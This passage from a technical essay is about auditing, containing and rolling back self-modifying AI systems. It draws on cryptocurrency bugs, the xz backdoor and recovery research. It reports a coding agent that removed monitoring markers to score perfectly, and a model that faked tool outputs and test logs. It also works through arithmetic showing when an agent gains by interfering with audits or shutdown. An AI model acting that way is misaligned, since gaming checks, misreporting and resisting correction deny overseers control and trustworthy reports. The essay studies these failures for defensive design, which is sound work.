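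| aiAuthZ | The agent and everything it reads | The gateway, its keys and its rules |

In aiAuthZ, someone with full control of the gateway can rewrite the whole log, and only an outside anchor would reveal the change. The gateway also holds the keys that authenticate users' messages, so its operator could forge a message from a user. This makes the log weak evidence in a dispute with that operator. Kodathala suggests that users digitally sign their messages with a key that only they have.

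Anchors and signatures can't help with an event that never reached the log. A missing step in a chain is fairly easy to notice because the digests before and after it don't match, but an unlogged outside effect leaves no such gap. If a bad version sent a message through an unmonitored channel, the log can look complete, and an auditor would have to look for the message where it arrived.

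## Containing the damage and rolling back

After someone discovers an exploited flaw, it can take months to work out which steps were bad, and the system may keep doing damage in the meantime. Its operators therefore have to contain the damage before they know how far it reaches.

Operators can start by refusing all further changes. This has to include changes that look like repairs, because a weakened checker might approve them. They can also quarantine every version since the earliest suspect step, either shutting it down or cutting it off from the outside, and keep copies for the auditor.

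Neither measure helps until somebody knows about the flaw, but a permanent cap on what the system can do limits even an exploit that nobody has noticed. In the ten-step example, the program could have moved deleted records to storage it could not erase and kept them there for a month. Anyone who noticed the bad deletion routine within that month could have recovered all the records.

### Zcash's limit on withdrawals

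Zcash, a digital currency, has relied on such a cap after two soundness bugs. Its users can keep coins in a shielded pool, which hides who pays whom and how much. Every payment in the pool carries a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that the payment follows the rules without revealing anything else about it. The computers that maintain the ledger, called nodes, check these proofs. If the check is unsound, someone can create coins from nothing and pass them on to people who can't tell they are counterfeit.

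Electric Coin Company (2019), which developed Zcash, disclosed the first bug eleven months after one of its cryptographers, Ariel Gabizon, found it. The bug affected Sprout, the original shielded pool. The published method for generating the proof system's parameters also produced unnecessary values, and anyone who had them could turn a proof of one statement into a valid-looking proof of another. Zcash's software left these values out, but they appeared in a public transcript of the ceremony that generated the parameters.

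Gabizon proposed an emergency upgrade. The four people who knew about the bug decided instead to hide the repair in a larger upgrade, and they took the transcript offline, claiming that someone had deleted it by accident. This kept the bug secret but left the flawed check in use for almost eight months. The company later found no sign that anyone had exploited the bug and argued that very few people had the skill to discover it. This suggests counterfeiting was unlikely but doesn't rule it out.

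The loss can't exceed the pool's balance, which anyone can calculate. Electric Coin Company's *Turnstile Enforcement Against Counterfeiting* explains that the amounts inside a pool are hidden, but the amount of every transfer into or out of it is public, so the balance is the deposits minus the withdrawals. Under a rule called ZIP 209, nodes reject any withdrawal that would make the balance negative. According to a Zcash Foundation design document, this keeps the total supply of coins within its limit even if a pool's proofs are flawed. In the forum thread *How does turnstile defense against counterfeiting work*, one user gave the Sprout pool's balance at the time as about 190,270 coins, which was the most a counterfeiter could still have withdrawn.

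This rule protects people outside the pool at the expense of those inside. Suppose users deposit 100 genuine coins, and a counterfeiter creates 40 more and withdraws them first. The balance falls to 60, so the owners of the 100 genuine coins can withdraw only 60 of them. In general, let B be the public balance, H the number of genuine coins that nobody has withdrawn, and C the number of counterfeit coins that have left. Then

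B = H − C

Only B is public, and Sprout's history shows how little we can learn about C from it. In November 2026, an upgrade made the coins remaining in Sprout unspendable. According to The Block's *Zcash's major network upgrade NU7 goes live on mainnet* (2026), about 12,224 were left, worth around $15 million at that day's price. C was therefore H − 12,224, but nobody knows H. If the owners of many more than 12,224 genuine coins had lost their keys, a counterfeiter could have withdrawn the difference without anyone noticing. Closing the pool ended the risk, but we can no longer find out whether anyone counterfeited coins. Any genuine owners who hadn't moved their coins in time lost them.

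#### The second bug

By then Zcash had faced the same problem on a larger scale. On 29 May 2026 Taylor Hornby, a security researcher working with the AI model Claude Opus 4.8, found a soundness bug in Orchard, then the main shielded pool. The bug had been there since Orchard opened in May 2022. Wilcox, McGee and Hornby (2026), in *The Orchard Counterfeiting Vulnerability*, report that Hornby's exploit could create unlimited coins on a test network. They thought it unlikely that anyone had exploited the bug earlier, but said that cryptography alone couldn't determine whether anyone had.

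Replay did not help here. The old proofs are still in the ledger, but they hide the inputs that the flawed check failed to constrain. The repair also changed the key that nodes use to check proofs, so the repaired check doesn't work on the old ones.

According to TradeInformer's *Zcash patches critical Orchard flaw that could have enabled unlimited counterfeit ZEC*, the developers this time disabled the Orchard pool on 2 June and restored it with a corrected check the next day, while the rest of the network kept running. Wilcox and colleagues date the repair slightly earlier. Either way, the bug was live for only a few days after its discovery, compared with months in 2018.

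The developers then opened a new pool, Ironwood, on 28 July and quarantined the old one, Orchard, by restricting it to withdrawals, according to The Block's *Zcash activates Ironwood upgrade, launching new shielded pool after Orchard vulnerability*. Galaxy Research put Orchard's balance at the time at about 3.66 million coins and says the pool no longer allows internal transfers. But the Zcash Foundation's *orchard_value_balance_non_negative*, a documentation page for its node software, says owners can still rearrange coins inside it. Whether internal transfers are possible could affect how easily a counterfeiter could pass fake coins to someone else in Orchard, but it doesn't affect how many can leave the pool.

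Zooko Wilcox, Zcash's founder, distinguishes two claims that people had been confusing, that nobody ever created counterfeit coins and that the current supply is sound. Bitcoinist's *Zcash Founder Says Ironwood Will Verify ZEC Supply On Day One* quotes him as saying that Ironwood was meant to establish the second. He is right that the supply can be sound even if someone created counterfeit coins, since the limit on withdrawals works however many there are. But some owners of genuine coins may still be unable to withdraw them. A reply to Wilcox's post on the Zcash forum objected that a quick counterfeiter could move fake coins out before the real owners moved theirs. Galaxy Research similarly says that whoever leaves last bears any shortfall.

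The equation above suggests that an empty Orchard pool would be a sign that someone had used the bug. This contradicts another claim by Galaxy Research, that if Orchard empties without a refused withdrawal, this will prove that nobody did. ZODL's *When will the migration to Ironwood be complete?* says that some Orchard owners have probably lost their keys for good, so H will never reach zero. If B did reach zero, C would equal H, which means that counterfeit coins would have left in place of the lost ones.

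CoinGape's *Zcash Urges $300M ZEC Migration From Sapling Over Security Fears* (2026) reports that Ironwood held about 85% of all shielded coins by late November. It also describes a proposal to close Sapling, another old pool, to new deposits, although nobody knows of a working attack on it. The proposal's supporters want to reduce the amount at risk before anyone finds an attack.

The same kind of cap can work for a chain of self-modifications if outsiders can count the capped quantity and the program enforcing the cap doesn't depend on the suspect checker. Money spent and records deleted are easy to count, but harm in general is not, because one message containing a password can do more damage than a thousand ordinary ones.

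### Truncation: the Bitcoin overflow

Once the damage has stopped spreading, the operators can decide what to discard. Bitcoin's developers had to do this in 2010. Bitcoin's ledger is a hash chain of blocks, each a batch of payments. On 15 August, block 74,638 included a payment that spent half a bitcoin and created more than 184 billion, although the rules cap the total supply at 21 million.

The nodes had checked that payment. They required that neither of the amounts paid out was negative and that the total paid out was no greater than the total spent. The software stored amounts in units of a hundred-millionth of a bitcoin, as signed 64-bit numbers, which can't go above 2⁶³ − 1. If a sum goes beyond that, it wraps around and becomes negative. The two amounts paid out were each 2⁶³ − 500,000 units:

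(2⁶³ − 500,000) + (2⁶³ − 500,000) = 2⁶⁴ − 1,000,000, which the software stored as −1,000,000

The total was thus −0.01 bitcoin, which is less than 0.5, so the nodes accepted the payment. They treated the difference of 0.51 bitcoin as a fee for the miner, the person whose computer had produced the block.

Jeff Garzik, a developer, pointed out the strange block on the Bitcoin forum about an hour later. Within hours Satoshi Nakamoto, Bitcoin's creator, released a repaired version of the software that rejected any payment of more than 21 million bitcoins. Nodes running it rejected block 74,638 and every block built on it, even those with harmless contents, because a valid block can't have an invalid ancestor.

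People whose computers had already stored the bad block had to do more than install the new version. Nakamoto told them to replace their copy of the ledger with one from before the bad block, or to delete the files and download everything again. The repaired node then checked the later blocks itself, so this recovery was a replay.

Bitcoin has no central operator who could order everyone to switch. Nodes follow the valid chain that took the most computing work to produce, which here was the longer one. Miners running the repaired software built a new branch from block 74,637, while others continued the bad one. The good branch overtook the bad one at block 74,691 the next day, and even the unrepaired nodes then switched to it. The network discarded the 53 blocks of the bad branch, from 74,638 to 74,690.

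Most of the payments in those blocks were legitimate, and most of these survived the rollback. A Bitcoin payment carries its owner's signature, which remains valid in another block as long as the coins it spends still exist there, so miners could include these payments again. The miners of the bad branch lost their rewards of 50 bitcoins per block, about 2,650 in all. Nobody else could have received that money yet, because miners must wait 100 blocks before spending a reward.

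A chain of self-modifications could have a similar waiting period, in which no later step may build on a new one until somebody has had time to re-check it. The system would improve more slowly, but truncating the chain would discard less work.

Truncation worked well here largely because Garzik noticed the block so soon. The Orchard bug, by contrast, had existed for four years. Rolling back to a state before it would have cancelled every Zcash payment since May 2022, and there may have been no counterfeit coins to remove.

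### Selective undo: Retro

Retro, a research system for repairing a Linux computer after an attack, tries to remove the attacker's changes and keep everyone else's work. Taesoo Kim, Xi Wang, Nickolai Zeldovich and Frans Kaashoek described it in 2010 in *Intrusion Recovery Using Selective Re-execution*. While the computer runs normally, Retro records each action and what the action read and changed. These records form an action history graph, whose links show how one action could have influenced another. Retro also keeps earlier versions of the files.

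Suppose an attacker adds an account for herself to the file that lists a computer's users. The next day an administrator adds an account for Alice, and then Bob, who has had an account for years, logs in. Truncation would delete Alice's account. Removing everything that had read the altered file would also cancel Bob's session, because the login program reads that file. Retro works as follows:

1. The administrator identifies the attacker's action.
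2. Retro restores the file to its state before that action and marks the action so that it won't run again.
3. It looks for later actions that used the file. The command that added Alice's account is one of them, so Retro runs it again on the restored file. The new file contains Alice but not the attacker.
4. It compares what Bob's login got from the file with what it would get now. Bob's own entry hasn't changed, so Retro leaves his session alone.
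5. If re-running an action changes its result, Retro repeats steps 3 and 4 for whatever used that result.

The comparison in step 4 keeps the repair small. It depends on recording that the login looked up one user, not just that it read the whole file. An auditor of a self-modifying system also has to choose how much detail to log. If the log records only that step 7 used version 6, the auditor must treat step 7 as dependent on everything in version 6. A log of the particular functions step 7 used may show that it never used the bad part.

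Kim and colleagues tested a prototype of Retro on ten attacks: two real ones, two difficult cases they invented and six from earlier research. Retro often repaired the computer without asking the user anything. Recording increased running time by 35% to 127% and used 4 to 150 gigabytes of storage a day, depending on the workload. The lower figures come from a website for submitting conference papers, under the workload of the last half hour before a deadline.

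A chain that changes itself a few times a day has much less to record than a computer that handles thousands of actions a second, so the amount of storage Retro needs is a poor guide to how much a chain would need. Retro's assumptions are more relevant. It assumes that the attacker has not taken over the operating-system kernel or altered the log, and that the administrator knows which action was the attack.

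The administrator's task is the harder one after a checker flaw, because nobody may know which certificates exploited it. Warp, which Ramesh Chandra and colleagues presented in 2011, avoids this problem for web applications. After developers fix a security bug, Warp uses the fixed code to re-run past requests that the fix could affect. An attack that relied on the bug then fails, and Warp repairs the consequences without anyone having to identify the attack. Warp reduces the server's throughput by 24% to 27% and uses 2 to 3.2 gigabytes of storage a day. The equivalent for a chain of self-modifications is to replay it with the repaired checker, then redo whatever followed from the rejected certificates.

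### openSUSE and the xz backdoor

Ordinary software distributions rarely have records as detailed as Retro's, and their maintainers may have to combine several remedies. In early 2024 someone using the name Jia Tan, who had become a trusted maintainer of the compression program xz, hid a back door in versions 5.6.0 and 5.6.1. On some Linux systems, the back door could let the attacker run commands through SSH, the remote login service. Andres Freund, a software engineer, noticed that his SSH logins were slow, traced the cause and published his findings on 29 March.

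openSUSE's rolling distribution, Tumbleweed, had been shipping the bad versions since 7 March. By 28 March its maintainers had gone back to the older 5.4 code and produced a new release of the distribution from a safe backup. They named the restored package "5.6.1.revertto5.4". A package manager normally installs whatever has the highest version number, so if they had called it 5.4, many computers would have kept the back door. The old code had to come back as a new version.

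The maintainers also dealt with damage that a package update can't repair. If a computer's SSH service had been open to the internet, openSUSE recommended reinstalling the whole system, because the back door was so sophisticated that a search might not find traces of its use. It also strongly advised users to replace any passwords and keys that an attacker could have taken. Everyone else only had to update and restart. The maintainers thus chose selective undo for xz itself and truncation for the computers most at risk.

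### Cutting off permissions

Restoring old code doesn't settle what the restored version is allowed to do. It might regain a spending allowance that the bad version has already used, and a forgotten copy of the bad version might still have working credentials. *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) proposes a way to handle permissions across such changes.

In their model, each running version is a generation. A ledger outside the system records every generation's permissions, and a separate program called a broker consults it before allowing any protected action, such as a payment. Each generation *g* has a unique identifier, a(*g*), and the ledger also keeps a set of identifiers, A(*g*), that covers all its ancestors:

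A(*g*) = A(parent of *g*) ∪ {a(*g*)}

The operators disable a bad generation by adding its identifier to a list of cuts. The broker refuses any request from a generation whose set includes an identifier on that list. If step 4 of a chain was bad, one entry blocks requests from version 4 and every version descended from it. This includes a copy that was offline at the time and starts up a month later, so nobody has to find that copy.

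A cut disables modifications whether or not they are harmful. In the ten-step example, it would disable the harmless compression from step 5 along with the deletion routine. The operators can still use the compression code, but they have to reintroduce it in a generation with a different ancestry.

#### A rollback counts as a new generation

The model treats code and permission to act separately, so a restored version is a new generation even if its files are identical to the old ones. It needs a new identifier and a new approval, and it doesn't recover money that earlier generations spent. If the outside authority granted 100 units and earlier generations spent 60, the restored version can have at most 40. The same accounting applies if a version splits in two. Otherwise, each copy could spend the full 100 units.

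The parent of the restored version is the version that was running just before the rollback, not the one whose code it copies. Suppose the operators discover trouble at version 10 and roll back to the code of version 3. The restored version descends from version 10, and therefore from version 4. If the operators then cut version 4, they also disable the restored version. If they cut version 4 before rolling back, version 10 can no longer have a valid successor.

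A single chain that has been cut in the middle therefore continues through what Zhu and Wang call an independent re-root. This requires that no active generation remains and that an authority outside the system's control issues a new grant based on new evidence. The new generation has no parent, so its ancestry contains none of the cut identifiers, but it may reuse code that an auditor has re-checked. The old list of cuts stays in force, and an overall ceiling still limits what any new grant can contain.

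#### Assumptions and tests

Zhu and Wang prove that their protocol has these properties under ten assumptions:

| Assumption | What has to be true |
|---|---|
| A1 | Every protected action goes through a broker |
| A2 | Nobody can forge identities or records from inside the system |
| A3 | Retired generations never become active again, and nobody can rewrite the ledger |
| A4 | The ledger knows the one parent of every generation that has one, and keeps the whole ancestry |
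| A5 | The ledger's description of permissions leaves out nothing relevant and adds them up correctly |
| A6 | Each change happens completely or not at all, even in a crash |
| A7 | The people or programs that approve a generation are independent of it |
| A8 | Successors never receive more than their predecessor had left |
| A9 | The broker checks the list of cuts before every protected action |
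| A10 | Repeating the same request doesn't charge for the action twice |

A1 and A4 look hardest to guarantee in practice. A system that finds an unmonitored network connection can bypass the ledger, as one agent bypassed the gateway in the aiAuthZ tests. As for A4, a version that copies itself to another machine doesn't register the copy. The copy can't make payments through the broker without a valid identity, but it can still do anything the broker doesn't control.

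Zhu and Wang tested an implementation on 32 prepared decisions, each in two software arrangements. All 64 results were as expected, with 28 actions allowed and 36 refused. A separate program accepted the records of these runs and rejected all 28 records that the researchers had deliberately falsified. The implementation also passed 16 tests with simulated crashes and 32 tests in which competing requests arrived in different orders.

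The researchers then repeated the 32 decisions with two existing systems, using one descendant produced by a system called OurArk and one change to an editing tool in the Darwin Gödel Machine. Perfect scores on cases chosen in advance show that the program follows its specification in those cases, but they don't estimate how it would do against an attacker looking for a case the researchers had missed. The implementation also leaves out part of A2, since it doesn't verify who sends a request and has no digital signatures.

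The model doesn't evaluate certificates, so if a flawed checker that counts as independent approves a bad generation, the ledger will activate that generation and only limit how much it can do. Someone still has to discover the bad step before anyone can cut it.

### What rollback cannot reach

Operators can't undo some effects. A merchant who shipped goods for a payment in one of Bitcoin's 53 discarded blocks could have lost the money if the buyer spent the same coins differently on the new branch. Removing the xz back door would not erase an attacker's copy of a password stolen through it. In such cases operators can only compensate, for example by changing the password. Retro does this in a small way by reporting the difference when a repair changes something a user has already seen on the screen.

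Effects outside the chain can also come back into it. Suppose a bad version published a software package, and a later, sound version downloaded it. The chain's log might show only an ordinary download, so an auditor who follows dependencies only inside the chain would miss the connection.

This is one way descendants of a bad step can remain undiscovered, and it makes reports of a successful rollback hard to interpret. If there are ten descendants and the operators find and remove eight, they have removed all the ones they know about but only 80% of the total, and the two survivors may be the ones best at avoiding notice.

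Two independent searches can give a rough estimate of the total number of descendants. Suppose a search of the logs finds eight, a search of the machines finds six, and four appear in both. The machine search found four of the eight in the logs, which suggests that it finds about half of all descendants. Its six would then be half of a total of twelve, two more than the searches found together. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake the same way. The estimate will be too low if some descendants are hidden from both searches, so it can suggest that some remain but can't prove that none do.

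In *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents*, Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026) surveyed 683 papers and found much work on blocking bad updates but little on repairing their descendants. They point out that an attacker needs only one route that works, while someone who claims to have recovered has to consider every place where the bad influence could become active again. They also recommend testing a repaired system after it has resumed changing itself, because a test immediately after the rollback may miss a dormant influence.

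Finally, the restored version may still have the original flaw. In the ten-step example, truncation restores version 3, whose checker has the bug that let step 4 through. The part of the system that proposes changes may well find the same exploit again, particularly if it searches automatically. Bitcoin's rollback would have failed this way if miners had discarded the 53 blocks but kept the old software, because anyone could have sent another payment that overflowed.

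Going back further doesn't necessarily help. Orchard had no sound version to return to until the developers wrote one. An older version is less likely to contain the attacker's work but more likely to contain bugs that others have since fixed. Debian, another Linux distribution, restored xz 5.4.5 after the attack, but the developer Joey Hess objected that this version also contained work by Jia Tan, whose contributions he counted at 750 or more. He suggested going back to 5.3.1, which would have meant reapplying security fixes made since then.

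The operators therefore have to repair the restored checker before it accepts anything else, and an outside checker has to examine that repair.

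## Whether the modified system would still permit an audit

Every recovery method described so far assumes that people can access the right records and that the system stops when told to. A bad modification can undermine both assumptions.

A system permits an audit if people outside it can do all of the following:

1. Obtain the code that is actually running, the certificate for every step and an unaltered log.
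2. Run a checker of their own choosing on this material.
3. Act on the result, by stopping the system, rolling it back or cutting off its permissions.

A system fails the first condition if it supplies clean source code but runs a binary containing Thompson's trap. It fails the second if only its own current checker can read its certificates. It fails the third if a version has copied itself to a machine that nobody controls, no matter how much the auditors have learned about that version.

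A modified system can permit an audit and still be unsafe. Version 9 in the ten-step example, which deletes old records, might permit a good audit but keep deleting records until somebody carried one out.

*Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) describes a broader property. A corrigible agent tolerates or assists outside correction. It must let its programmers alter it or turn it off, must not deceive or manipulate them, and should tend to repair broken safety measures or at least report them. A corrigible system that noticed a weakness in its own checker would therefore tell somebody, whereas a system that merely permits an audit could wait for the auditors to find it. However, *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, a paper for a January 2026 workshop) proves that an agent can be corrigible without benefiting people, or the reverse.

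### Unable to block an audit, or unwilling to

A system may permit an audit because it can't interfere, for instance because the log is on a machine it can't reach. It may also be able to interfere but never do so, because nothing in its program or goals leads it to. A goal here is whatever an agent uses to rank outcomes, and "wanting" an outcome means only ranking it higher.

After an exploited flaw, auditors can learn much more about what the system is able to do than about what it is inclined to do. They can check who holds the log's keys and use the system's account to try to overwrite a log entry. But the system's inclinations depend on code that the suspect steps may have rewritten. Asking the system does not help, because its answer may be false, just as Rocq's own command kept wrongly reporting that universe checking was on.

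Soares and colleagues nevertheless warn against relying on barriers alone. They think it unwise to build a system that "wants to resist its creators but cannot", because a system smarter than people might get around limits that people thought were secure. They think a penalty for deception doesn't solve this, because it gives the agent a reason to look for ways to mislead people that the penalty's definition of deception doesn't cover. They consider any program that runs such a search dangerous, even if everyone expects the search to fail.

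This is good advice for designers, but auditors can't choose the goals of a system that a bad step has already changed. They have to rely on whatever barriers exist.

Auditing can also make the remaining versions harder to judge. Chen and colleagues note that rollbacks and new safeguards influence which changes a system later proposes and keeps. If the maintainers discard every version whose records look suspicious, the remaining versions will include any whose interference nobody noticed.

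### Why a bad step could protect itself

Omohundro (2008), in *The Basic AI Drives*, gave a well-known reason to expect resistance. He argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will have certain tendencies unless somebody explicitly counteracts them. One of these is to protect their goals:

1. An agent chooses the actions that it expects to promote its present goal.
2. A future version with the same goal will usually promote that goal better than a version with a different one.
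3. Judged by the present goal, a change of goal is therefore a loss, and the agent has a reason to prevent it.

*rational agents have universal drives* (2013) illustrates this with a chess-playing robot. The robot would resist any attempt to add checkers to its goal, because it would then play less chess.

Suppose a bad certificate leads the checker to accept a change that replaces an agent's goal G with another goal, H. Before the change, the argument implied that the agent had a reason to protect G. Afterward, the agent ranks outcomes by H, and restoring G would be a loss by that standard. The agent therefore has a reason to prevent a rollback, although nobody programmed it to resist one.

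In an example with invented numbers, the agent expects 100 points, as judged by H, if it keeps running and 10 if an audit ends in a rollback. The chance of a rollback is 50% if the agent cooperates and 10% if it interferes with the audit, but interfering subtracts 5 points. Interference would therefore raise its expected score from 55 points to 86.

Cooperate: 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 10 = 55

Interfere: 0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 10 − 5 = 86

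In general, interference pays if

(reduction in the chance of a rollback) × (loss from a rollback) > (cost of interfering)

Here the left side is 0.4 × 90 = 36 and the right side is 5. Barriers and goals both affect the left side. It is zero if the agent can't affect the chance of a rollback, even if H is a terrible goal. It is also zero if the agent would lose nothing from a rollback by its own standard.

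Soares and colleagues add that an agent might behave as its programmers intended only until it was powerful enough to avoid correction. Good behaviour during an audit is then weak evidence about the agent's goal, because an agent with a goal its programmers didn't intend would also behave well.

### When the argument doesn't apply

Many faults don't change a system's goal. The program in the ten-step example stores records and doesn't rank outcomes, so its missing termination proof wouldn't make it resist an audit or repair. The flawed kernels of Lean and Rocq didn't resist repair either. Most of the practical evidence about recovering from checker flaws comes from programs like these, so it may understate how hard recovery would be with agents that plan.

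It is also uncertain how many agents the argument applies to. *AI prediction case study 5* separates the claim that a generic AI could end up with Omohundro's drives from the stronger claim that it very likely would. It finds that Omohundro's paper strongly supports the weaker claim, and notes that he expects similar behaviour from all agents that maximise a utility function, the numerical measure of how good an outcome is. An agent that follows fixed rules, or pursues a goal only until a task ends, might have little reason to protect its future goals.

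Even among agents that maximise utility, the result depends on how they value their future versions. Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, compare three kinds. All of them add up the utility they expect at each future step, giving later steps less weight, but they differ in which utility function they use and in whose decisions they expect:

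| Agent | Utility function that judges the future | Decisions it expects | View of self-modification | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | The future version's | Either version's | Seeks it | Cares only about survival |
| Ignorant | The present one | The present version's | Indifferent | Damages itself |
| Realistic | The present one | The future version's | Avoids harmful changes | Resists correction |

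Their example of a hedonistic agent also involves a chess player. It earns rewards for legal moves and wins, but a bug in its text interface lets it replace its utility function with one that always returns 1, the maximum. If γ is the factor by which each later step counts for less, the most that any agent can expect is

1 + γ + γ² + … = 1 / (1 − γ)

The hedonistic agent reaches this maximum at once, whatever happens on the board. After that, it only has to make sure that nobody restores the old function. This doesn't always lead to resistance, since Everitt and colleagues say that such an agent might not care whether anyone shut it down.

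A realistic agent would not exploit the bug, because its future self would then play worse chess. Everitt and colleagues prove that, judged by the original utility function, every later version of a realistic agent acts as well as the original would have. Orseau and Ring had discussed an equivalent way of valuing the future in 2011. Bill Hibbard's *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) contains a narrower result, which assumes that an agent modifies itself only if it expects a strict gain.

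The theorem holds only if the first version chooses optimally and knows what each modification would do. Its utility function and its beliefs about the world must not depend on which modifications it has made. The guarantee covers only situations that the agent reaches by acting optimally.

An exploited flaw can violate the condition that the agent knows what a modification would do. A realistic agent wouldn't knowingly exchange G for H, but it might do so if its checker accepted a false proof that the exchange served G. If the new version is also realistic, it has a reason to keep H. Everitt and colleagues say that a realistic agent will resist its designers' attempts to correct a badly chosen utility function. But their formal model covers only changes the agent makes to itself, so this claim is an inference from the theorem.

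An ignorant agent expects to keep deciding as it does now whatever happens to its code, so it should see no loss in a rollback that only changes how it will decide later. But auditors can't rely on it to keep its records intact, because it fails in the same way to foresee the effects of any modification that would break them.

### The agent that removed the markers

Interference with monitoring doesn't require a goal that needs protecting. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, describe a clear example. Their system is a coding agent that rewrites its own program, built around a language model that stays the same throughout. An outer program, which the agent can't change, runs the process:

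1. It picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents, favouring those with high scores and few descendants.
2. The parent studies its own test results, and the system turns them into a proposal for a new feature.
3. The parent adds the feature to its own code, which produces a new agent.
4. The outer program tests the new agent and adds it to the archive if it can still edit code.

In the main experiment, 80 rounds of this raised the share of SWE-bench tasks solved, which are real software problems, from 20% to 50%.

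Zhang and colleagues also tried to stop the model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from inventing tool results. When its input was very long, it sometimes wrote out a tool call and a made-up result without running the tool. *The Darwin Gödel Machine*, by Sakana AI, which worked on the system, describes a case in which the agent faked a log of successful tests. The log became part of its later input, and the agent wrongly concluded that its code had passed.

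To detect imitated tool calls, the researchers had the agent's program record special markers whenever a tool ran. If the markers appeared in the model's own text, the model had imitated a tool call. An agent could earn one point per task for inventing no tool calls and a second if it also used tools in every call to the model. Its score was the average over three tasks. The researchers hid the checking functions from the agent while it modified itself, because agents exploited the score more often when they could see those functions.

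The process ran for 150 rounds. Agent 96 scored 1.67 by honest means, after its ancestors had improved the recording of tool use and tried several ways of removing invented results. Agent 114 scored a perfect 2.0 after only two modifications, but without solving the problem. One of those modifications had removed the markers that the checking functions looked for, despite an instruction to leave them alone, so the functions found nothing. Sakana AI says the stored lineage of every change let the researchers trace this quickly.

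The monitoring failed where the evidence came from code that the agent could edit. Hiding the checking functions wasn't enough, because the agent could still change the markers they looked for. The archive was part of the fixed outer program, so the researchers could compare agent 114 with its parent and see what had changed.

Nothing in the experiment suggests that agent 114 was trying to preserve a goal or escape an audit. The score rewarded having no detected inventions, and removing the means of detection was a quick way to achieve that. This makes the objection that many faults change no goal less reassuring, since a system can disable its monitoring just because that improves a score.

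The example also favours the auditors, because a perfect score after two modifications is likely to draw scrutiny and 150 changes are few enough for people to read. A version that removed the markers and scored 1.5 might have gone unnoticed. If nobody had noticed agent 114, its high score would have made it a likely parent for further agents, because the outer program could not distinguish a real improvement from a disabled test.

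### Making correction acceptable to the agent

Designers might try to remove an agent's reason to resist correction by making correction worth as much to the agent as continuing. Soares and colleagues examine this in a small model of a shutdown button. The agent acts, its programmers press the button or don't, and the agent acts again. If they press it, the agent receives a fixed reward for shutting down. Soares and colleagues prove that the agent has an incentive to prevent the press if the reward is too low and to cause it if the reward is too high.

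The earlier calculation shows both effects. If a rollback is worth *c* points to the agent instead of 10, cooperating is worth 50 + 0.5*c* and interfering is worth 85 + 0.1*c*, so the agent does better by interfering when *c* is below 87.5. If the agent could also give up 5 points to raise the chance of a rollback to 90%, doing so would be worth 5 + 0.9*c*, which is better than cooperating when *c* is above 112.5. The agent leaves the audit alone only when *c* is between those values. If the reward is too high, an agent might even cause harm deliberately to make its programmers press the button.

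Setting *c* to exactly 100 makes the agent indifferent, so it has no reason to maintain the button. An article on this method, *utility indifference*, argues that such an agent behaves as if only the case without a press mattered, and that it would not keep its shutdown function if it could modify itself. This is a serious defect in a chain of self-modifications, since a routine improvement could remove the ability to correct the system.

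Soares and colleagues require an agent to create successors only if those successors also obey shutdown commands. In 2015 they knew of no utility function that met this and their other requirements. Nayebi claims to have found the first complete solution for a game in which an assistant can act, wait for a person's approval or switch itself off. His assistant has separate utilities for deferring to people, keeping the switch working, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects and doing its task. He weights them so that no possible gain on the task can make up for failing to defer. Another theorem, which covers agents that create successors, gives an upper bound on the probability of a violation if the agent has learned these utilities with small errors.

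That guarantee covers agents that still have these utilities and weights. A bad step could change both, and Nayebi treats agents that an attacker has altered as a separate problem. He proves that no general method can decide whether an arbitrary altered agent will ever violate corrigibility. The proof uses the halting problem, which is to decide for any program whether it will finish, and which is known to be unsolvable. An agent could run some program and disable its off switch if the program ever finishes. Anyone who could always tell whether such an agent was safe could also tell whether any program finishes, which is impossible.

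### Auditability as a condition of every change

The result about arbitrary agents doesn't rule out a stricter policy for the chain itself. The checker could reject every modification that comes without a proof that the new version still permits an audit. Let A(S) mean that version S permits one. The certificate for step *i* would then have to prove this:

if Sᵢ₋₁ meets φ and A(Sᵢ₋₁) holds, then Sᵢ meets φ and A(Sᵢ) holds

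The induction used earlier for φ then also covers auditability. The policy would reject some harmless changes because they lack a proof. Nayebi shows that one can certify an agent's safety over a limited number of steps, which suggests a milder rule. Each certificate could guarantee auditability only until the next scheduled audit, and the system would have to stop if nobody renewed the certificate.

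With a sound checker, this rule would prevent accidents such as an optimisation that drops part of the log. It does not protect against an exploited flaw, because the proof of auditability goes through the same flawed checker. In the ten-step example, the contradiction behind step 9 could also have been used to prove A(S₉).

Re-checking with an outside checker is circular if the system holds the certificates. The auditors need the certificates to establish that the system permits an audit, but they can get the certificates only if it permits one.

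### Keeping the decision outside the system

Auditors don't have to rely on the system for its records if the log, the certificates, the keys and the checker that decides on each change are kept where the system can't modify them. A separate program that starts each version can compute the digest of its binary, so the auditors also know what ran. If a bad step weakens a checker inside the system, that checker can only help to propose changes, because the external checker decides whether to accept them.

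Zhu and Wang apply this principle to permissions. Their protocol assumes that an adversary controls everything inside the running versions, including the planner, the memory and the choice of language model. A new version waits in quarantine while others collect evidence about it. It can submit a report on itself, but it can't activate itself. It also can't get around this by supplying several reviewers under different names, because under the protocol reviewers' independence depends on who controls them.

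If the ledger can't obtain current evidence, it blocks the action or keeps the version in quarantine. Auditors could use the same default, suspending the permissions of any system that fails to supply something they need until it does. They wouldn't have to determine whether the failure was deliberate. This works only for actions that must pass through the outside program. Even then, a log kept elsewhere can contain false reports from a version that has already been compromised.

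The outside checker may also have soundness bugs that could let a bad version through. But that version can't change the checker that accepted it. People can repair the checker and recheck the old certificates, as Lean's users could after July 2026.

### What a fixed checker costs

A system that can't change its checker can accept only changes that the checker can verify. Milawa's sample proof, for example, was too large to construct in Level 1's tiny steps, so a chain restricted to Level 1 could not have accepted a change that depended on that proof. Under the same restriction, the Gödel machine could no longer rewrite its own proof searcher and axioms.

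People could still upgrade the outside checker themselves, using fidelity proofs like Milawa's, as long as they kept the old checkers and certificates to replay later. But upgrades would then have to wait for people, and these delays would increasingly hold back a system that improves quickly.

Zhang and colleagues kept their outer program fixed because their computing budget was limited, and they acknowledge that this may hold back the system's progress. They propose letting future agents modify the outer program. For safety, they also suggest giving a system an unmodifiable part that can evaluate and halt the rest. The two ideas are compatible only if the agents cannot rewrite that part or the archive it relies on.

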